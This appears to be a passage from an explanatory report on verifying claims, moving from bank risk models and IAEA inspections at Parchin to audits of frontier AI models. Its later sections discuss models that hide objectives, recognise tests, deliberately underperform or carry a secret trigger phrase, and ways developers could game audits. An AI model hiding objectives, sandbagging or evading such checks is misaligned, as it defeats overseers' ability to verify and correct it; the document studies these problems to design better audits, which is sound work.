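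In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compare different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default. Large American loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that lend jointly to one company. Every bank in the syndicate has to estimate that company's chance of default, so differences between their estimates cannot come from differences between borrowers.

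Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. Across a whole portfolio, the difference was as much as 1 percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. A bank's estimates also tended to fall when its capital did, so a permanently optimistic culture cannot explain the pattern. The bias was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where understating risk saves more capital or is harder to notice. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well.

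Both studies make a strong case that incentives distorted the reports. They offer less evidence about negotiation, since neither observed the talks between banks and supervisors. Tougher conditions for approval might have prevented the distortion, or supervisors might have needed more staff to enforce the existing conditions.

Part of the problem is statistical and would remain even with honest banks and enough supervisory staff. Suppose a bank reports a 1% default rate on a group of 1,000 loans when the true rate is 1.5%. The supervisor expects about 10 defaults in a year and, to avoid accusing more than one honest bank in 20, objects only if there are at least 16. The bank that understated its rate would reach 16 only about 43% of the time. With 10,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 100 defaults and see about 150, so it would almost always notice. Real defaults cluster, which makes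 the test harder. A national register can reveal a bias that a supervisor examining one model at one bank would often miss.

Closer inspection helps find errors in banks' models. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 large banks and uncovered errors that nobody could have found from published accounts. Correcting them raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are calculated, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models concerned.

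Regulators have also reduced their reliance on the models. Rules agreed in 2017 and now being phased in prevent a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of what the fixed weights would give. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example, the minimum would be €58,000 a loan, so the bank would gain nothing by lowering an estimate already near 0.5%. However, a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than it needs.

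### How inspectors negotiate with a state

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Much of the agreement follows a standard text. The country and the agency then negotiate the practical details, including an attachment for each nuclear plant. The attachment specifies where inspectors may take measurements, which records the operator keeps and how often inspectors will visit. The country can refuse individual inspectors.

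These arrangements work best at plants that the state has declared. States can choose to adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but lets the state protect secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2006, which made it particularly hard for inspectors to get access to a military site without declared nuclear material.

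### The samples from Parchin

The IAEA had information that in 2000 Iran had installed a steel chamber at Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors visited buildings at Parchin in 2005, but not the one that later interested them. When the agency asked for access in early 2012, Iran refused, and satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

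On July 14, 2015, Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers and agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle questions about its past nuclear work. A separate, confidential arrangement covered Parchin. Under a draft that the Associated Press published in August, Iran would supply photographs, videos and samples, including seven samples from inside a building there.

Iranian technicians took the samples in September by wiping surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles. An Iranian spokesman said no inspectors were present. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, visited the building on September 20 and confirmed the next day that Iranians had done the wiping. He said the agency had monitored the process, taken responsibility for it and used established methods to authenticate the samples. Such methods can include choosing where to wipe, supplying sealed sampling kits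 and watching by camera. The agency did not publish the final terms, so outsiders could not check which of these methods it used.

Critics included Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, who thought inspectors should be present and take samples themselves. Amano replied that the agency had let states' representatives do such work before without compromising the results. The samples may well have been genuine, but an inspector in the room can also notice fresh paint or a drain and decide to sample there, which is harder with an agreed list of locations.

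The agency reported its findings on December 2, 2015. The chamber was not in the building, which showed signs of recent refurbishment. The samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to establish that anyone had used nuclear material there. But the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency also concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

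The arrangement produced evidence that the agency had sought for more than three years, and enough to reject part of Iran's account, but it did not settle the main question. The delay probably did more damage than the choice of who took the samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 50% chance of past uranium experiments in a building, and that sampling would reveal them 80% of the time. Finding nothing would lower the estimate to 17%. If cleaning during the delay had cut the chance of detection to 20%, finding nothing would lower it only to 44%, no matter how carefully the agency authenticated the samples.

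Cleaning a site doesn't always remove the evidence, though. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building. Inspectors then took their own samples and found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested enrichment equipment there. Sampling may have worked better at Kalaye than at Parchin partly because inspectors were present. But the only reason may be that Iran cleaned Kalaye less thoroughly, or that Parchin always had much less uranium.

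More evidence about Parchin emerged without Iran's agreement. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published photographs from the archive that it said showed explosive chambers at the site.

### When public bodies gather and judge the evidence

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out who should audit advanced AI. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and military contractors. For each, they examined who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

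Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing and inspection when risks are uncertain, outsiders could be seriously harmed, claims are expensive to verify and the evidence is sensitive. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies, where there are fewer audits to carry out. Private auditors do more when tests are standardised and there are many products to check.

| Regime | Average score for risk, market and audit conditions (1 = low, 3 = high) | Who gathers and judges evidence | Public auditing staff, scaled to the size of the US AI industry |
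|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies and the plants' own staff gather it; public bodies judge it | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | Public bodies have a large role in both | 600–900 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors do both; public bodies check the auditors | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Mostly private auditors | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the regimes work or establish what caused the differences. The scores also rely on rough proxies, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern. A public body with a large formal role can still delegate much of that role to others, as happened with the 737 MAX.

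Their three steps help locate the weak point in each case above. In Facebook's early assessments, a private firm gathered and judged the evidence, but Facebook had written the criteria. Bank supervisors judge the models, but the banks produce the estimates. At Parchin, a public body judged the samples, but the state under investigation collected them.

None of the three cases isolates the effect of who pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which Stein and colleagues cite. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors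 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the reform made several changes at once, the change in who paid may explain only part of these results.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out the tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical risks, such as those to national security. This could take hundreds of staff in the US or the EU. Private auditors could examine companies' governance and run standard tests through ordinary model access, under public oversight that includes accreditation and penalties for poor work. PwC's assessments of Facebook were governance audits of roughly this kind, so the oversight would also have to cover who writes the audit criteria.

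## Studies comparing safety claims with the access needed to check them

Even a well-staffed public auditor can check only what it has access to. Several recent studies therefore compare the safety claims in AI laws, frameworks and company documents with the access that reviewers usually get. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reaches the most critical conclusion. It is a position paper that uses a survey of documents to support its argument.

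They argue that governments now expect evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while most reviewers observe only how a model behaves when prompted. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

### How the study coded 21 documents

Seth and Sankarapu chose seven main cases for variety of region and legal form, then extended the list to 21 laws, standards and frameworks. Their counts therefore don't represent AI rules in general.

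For each document, the researchers recorded how much access is needed for the evidence it accepts, on a scale that runs from queries, through company documents and a partial view of the model's internals, to full access and inspection by the state. They compared this with the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Green means that this access is enough, Amber means that controlled access to more of the model would be enough, and Red means that evaluators would need access or tools that nobody yet uses at scale.

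| Coding | Number | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Part Green, part Amber | 1 | Singapore's governance framework and its AI Verify testing toolkit |
| Amber | 16 | Among others, the EU AI Act's article on the riskiest general-purpose models, South Korea's AI law and developers' own safety frameworks |
| Red | 3 | The EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed |
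| Not coded | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

Singapore did best because tests can settle most of the claims in its toolkit, such as the claim that a system's bias stays within a stated limit.

The coding is less reliable than it appears in the table. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They refer to four Red rows, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also list a 2017 strategy from the United Arab Emirates among the documents that followed a 2019 baseline.

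A more serious problem is that the colours don't follow the stated rule. The EU article on the riskiest models and SB 53 have the same access code, but one is Amber and the other Red. Another eight documents assume only query access, which evaluators routinely have, so the rule should make them Green, but all eight are Amber. The colours seem to show whether the accepted evidence could verify a claim that the coders read into the document. That is sensible to measure, but the result depends heavily on the coders' reading. For SB 53, they assume that a developer's risk summary implies a claim that the model has no hidden objectives, but a developer could presumably comply with a summary that admits it doesn't know whether the model has any. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these documents deliberately ask for a careful process, not proof of an outcome.

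Their main finding is that every document makes at least one claim that cannot be checked with current access. This holds when they recode the five most debatable Amber rows, but it would hold under almost any recoding, because it follows from their premise that behavioural tests cannot show that a hidden property is absent. The finding therefore depends more on that premise than on the counts.

### Which claims behavioural tests can support

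Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model's bias is within certain limits, that the model resists specified inputs, or that it has a particular ability. They think these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had it.

Behavioural tests can provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, unless the model would hide one perfectly. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the tests would expose it 80% of the time. A clean result lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the model recognises most tests and the chance of exposure is only 5%, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the exposure rate, which nobody can measure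 well for a new model. Recent models often recognise tests, so the lower exposure rate may be closer to the truth.

Seth and Sankarapu's list of claim types leaves out perhaps the most common safety claim, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Elsewhere they say behavioural tests are often adequate to show narrow limits on a model's abilities, but not to rule out catastrophic abilities. The difference is probably one of degree. Several weeks of testing without safeguards, including attempts to train the ability back in, can make it unlikely that reviewers have missed a dangerous ability, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

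Looking inside the model may help with the harder claims. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such probes would still produce many false alarms if deception is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them will flag about 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so about 9% of its alarms will be right.

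Seth and Sankarapu also cite a game in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. The result supports deeper access in general, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed. They don't consider these methods mature enough to close the gap alone.

### Incentives as an explanation

Seth and Sankarapu attribute the gap to three pressures. Developers want to release quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Once such tests count as proof under one set of rules, that standard is likely to be copied in later rules. They call this an "incentive gradient" and present it as a pattern, not a proven cause.

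Their best example is California, where SB 1047 would have required an outside party to determine safety, but its successor relies on disclosure. Their other evidence includes the renaming of the British and American safety institutes and the change of theme at international AI summits from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026. Names are weak evidence, because the British institute has published some of the most revealing tests of model behaviour since replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

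Bargaining could also produce this pattern, since a developer exposes fewer secrets by letting reviewers query a model than by opening its files. The study contains no records of negotiations, so it can't show whether officials were refused deeper access or never asked for it. Access has since deepened in some cases, most clearly in Anthropic's October agreement with METR.

### Levels of assurance and levels of access

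Two papers from January 2026 propose scales that would let the parties say more precisely what a review can establish. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence to place in an audit of a company.

| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, limited company information | No sign in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
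| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of internals, company records, interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models, constant monitoring, accounts of computing power | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
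| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept an agreed limit, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

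They want auditors to examine the whole company because a reviewer can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the risk. Outsiders can learn little from a well-protected public product about an internal model with more permissions and fewer safeguards. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would give companies the same incentive to grant access as in the unravelling argument. They don't estimate how many false claims an audit at each level would catch, and they describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

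In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (ALs) for testing a single model for dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, earlier snapshots, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, the developer's word about its own tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
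| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses from the filters | How the developer ran its own tests, more of the product's settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal states, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL3 and AAL-3 are very different despite their similar names. An evaluator could have AL3 for six weeks and learn nothing about the company's other models.

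By this standard, the one-week reviews that some Claude models received fall short of even the lowest level. AL2 has the same minimum time as AL1, although evaluators have more to do. Charnock and colleagues note that deeper access usually takes longer to use, so an evaluator that is allowed to fine-tune a model but gets no extra days may gain little.

They also conclude that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only after a secret five-word phrase. If the words come from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases. An evaluator who tries a million a day for 20 days has about one chance in five trillion of finding the right one. Another month of trying would hardly help, but examining the model's internals might.

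### Three claims and the levels they need

The claims in this table are invented, and neither paper makes these matches.

| Claim | What the reviewer has to do | Access Level | Assurance Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: even after fine-tuning, the model completes at most 10% of a fixed set of hacking tasks | Fine-tune a version without safeguards and run the tasks repeatedly | AL2 | AAL-2 |
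| Safeguards: the product on sale blocks 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with biological weapons | Attack the protected system and confirm that its settings match the product's | AL1, or AL2 for attacks that use the filters' responses | AAL-2 |
| Company conduct: staff investigate every serious alert about an internal AI agent within 24 hours | Compare alert logs with other records and interview staff | None is enough | AAL-2 for honest mistakes, AAL-3 for concealment |

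Small changes in a claim's wording can change the level of access needed to check it. Without the words "even after fine-tuning", AL1 might be enough to check the capability claim. The parties can therefore make a claim easier to check by narrowing it, as long as the developer doesn't then advertise the broader version.

Checking the safeguards claim requires AAL-2, mainly because that is the lowest level at which auditors confirm that the system they tested is the one on sale. For the conduct claim, suppose the company logged 2,000 serious alerts and handled 2% of them late. A random sample of 100 would include at least one late case about 87% of the time. But if staff had deleted the embarrassing alerts from the log, no sample would reveal them. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, whereas an AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment.

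### Proposed standard terms

Standard terms would leave developers and evaluators with less to negotiate, but the main proposals differ. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, want the parties to settle access rights before the review begins. The Frontier Model Forum describes its member companies' practices. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published technical guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

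| Term | Charnock and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on them, and model alignment | Capabilities and safeguards, at times and depths the developer chooses | Automated tests of capability |
| Access | Equal to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | The minimum information necessary | – |
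| Records | Limits on copying and keeping sensitive material | Strict confidentiality and data handling | Full logs of inputs, outputs and settings |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control | Left to future work | – |
| Redaction | Only narrowly defined sensitive information, with a statement of whether it affects the conclusions | Left to future work | – |

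A dash marks a term that the document does not set.

The forum and Charnock and colleagues disagree most over who has to justify a request for records. Suppose a reviewer testing a company's monitoring finds that some activity is missing from the logs. Under the forum's principle, the reviewer has to show that more records are necessary, which is hard to do before seeing them. Under Charnock and colleagues' terms, the company has to hand over relevant records or explain its refusal. This second approach is better for following up surprises, but the forum's exposes fewer secrets, so more companies might accept it. The forum's account dates from August 2025, however, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised evaluators access like an employee's.

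Charnock and colleagues ask for stronger publication terms than companies have usually granted. They want the developer to publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations and its reasons for rejecting any of them. They conclude that developers should not be able to block findings, even though exit clauses appeal to developers. They concede that more detailed reports, or a duty to report serious concerns to a government, could make companies less willing to take part.

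The forum does not oppose such terms. It leaves the rules for sharing findings to later work, so in practice each contract sets them. The network's guidance covers how to run a test, so it doesn't conflict with either proposal on publication or redaction. It applies only to the first of the three sample claims, because it excludes tests of safeguards and doesn't address company conduct.

Record-keeping could still cause a dispute. The network wants evaluators to keep full logs so that others can check a result, while the other two proposals restrict what may leave the company. A third party could hold the logs as a compromise, an option that Charnock and colleagues mention for evaluators' notes. If the company holds the logs, anyone who later doubts the review has to ask the company for the evidence.

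### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have confidential information, including their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this information is hard to protect when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record it.

Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

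P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer).

An evaluator needs to know exactly which version of a system it is testing, but the developer may prefer not to reveal this. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could supply a cautious version for the test and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. A developer that disputes a bad result may also want to see the test questions.

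Secure hardware could make such an identifier trustworthy. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit inside one could work as follows:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions.
2. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the model, the questions and the testing program. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint.
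3. The program runs the test and releases only the results that the parties agreed to release.
4. The hardware signs a certificate that links those results to the fingerprints.

The certificate, called an attestation, shows that a particular program ran particular questions on a particular model and produced a particular score. Outsiders could verify this without seeing the model or the questions, so they would no longer have to take the reviewer's word for which test it ran.

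Reviewers would still need to know that customers are using the model that was tested. Even if the model's fingerprint matches, the company may have changed the filters, instructions or tools around it. A company could also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and the certificate for that pass would be genuine. The agreement therefore has to require the company to publish every attempt. Everyone also has to trust the hardware. At Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level, auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

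The technology is still limited. Brundage and colleagues report trials involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They think fully studying the internals of models above about 400 billion parameters is impractical for now.

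The proposed pilot would run inside an enclave. The developer would support a claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones its refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside body would set minimum standards for this evidence. To prevent two of the most damaging concessions in a negotiation, the developer and verifier could agree on stricter standards but not looser ones, and the verifier would have to publish failures.

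The pilot does not test the claims that most worry Seth and Sankarapu. Its example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which behavioural tests can already check fairly well. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A certificate can't show that a test is relevant to the claim. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking contests, which may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. Even if an enclave proved that a model solved only 12% of the puzzles, the developer's claim about real attacks would be no better supported.

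The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, explain why the tasks represent it, and compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample. It warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

It also recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed attempts, because a model may have misunderstood the instructions or given a correct answer in the wrong format. An enclave that releases only a score would hide such mistakes, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would look reassuring even if they had caused it.

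One possible compromise follows the network's advice to use roughly 70% to 80% of the test questions to adjust the test and keep the rest for the final measurement. With 500 questions, the two sides could study the transcripts for 375 together and correct any problems, then run the other 125 in the enclave. The developer would never see those 125, but the result would be less precise. For a score of 10%, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for all 500. Someone who understands real attacks would still have to read the questions and judge whether they are realistic.
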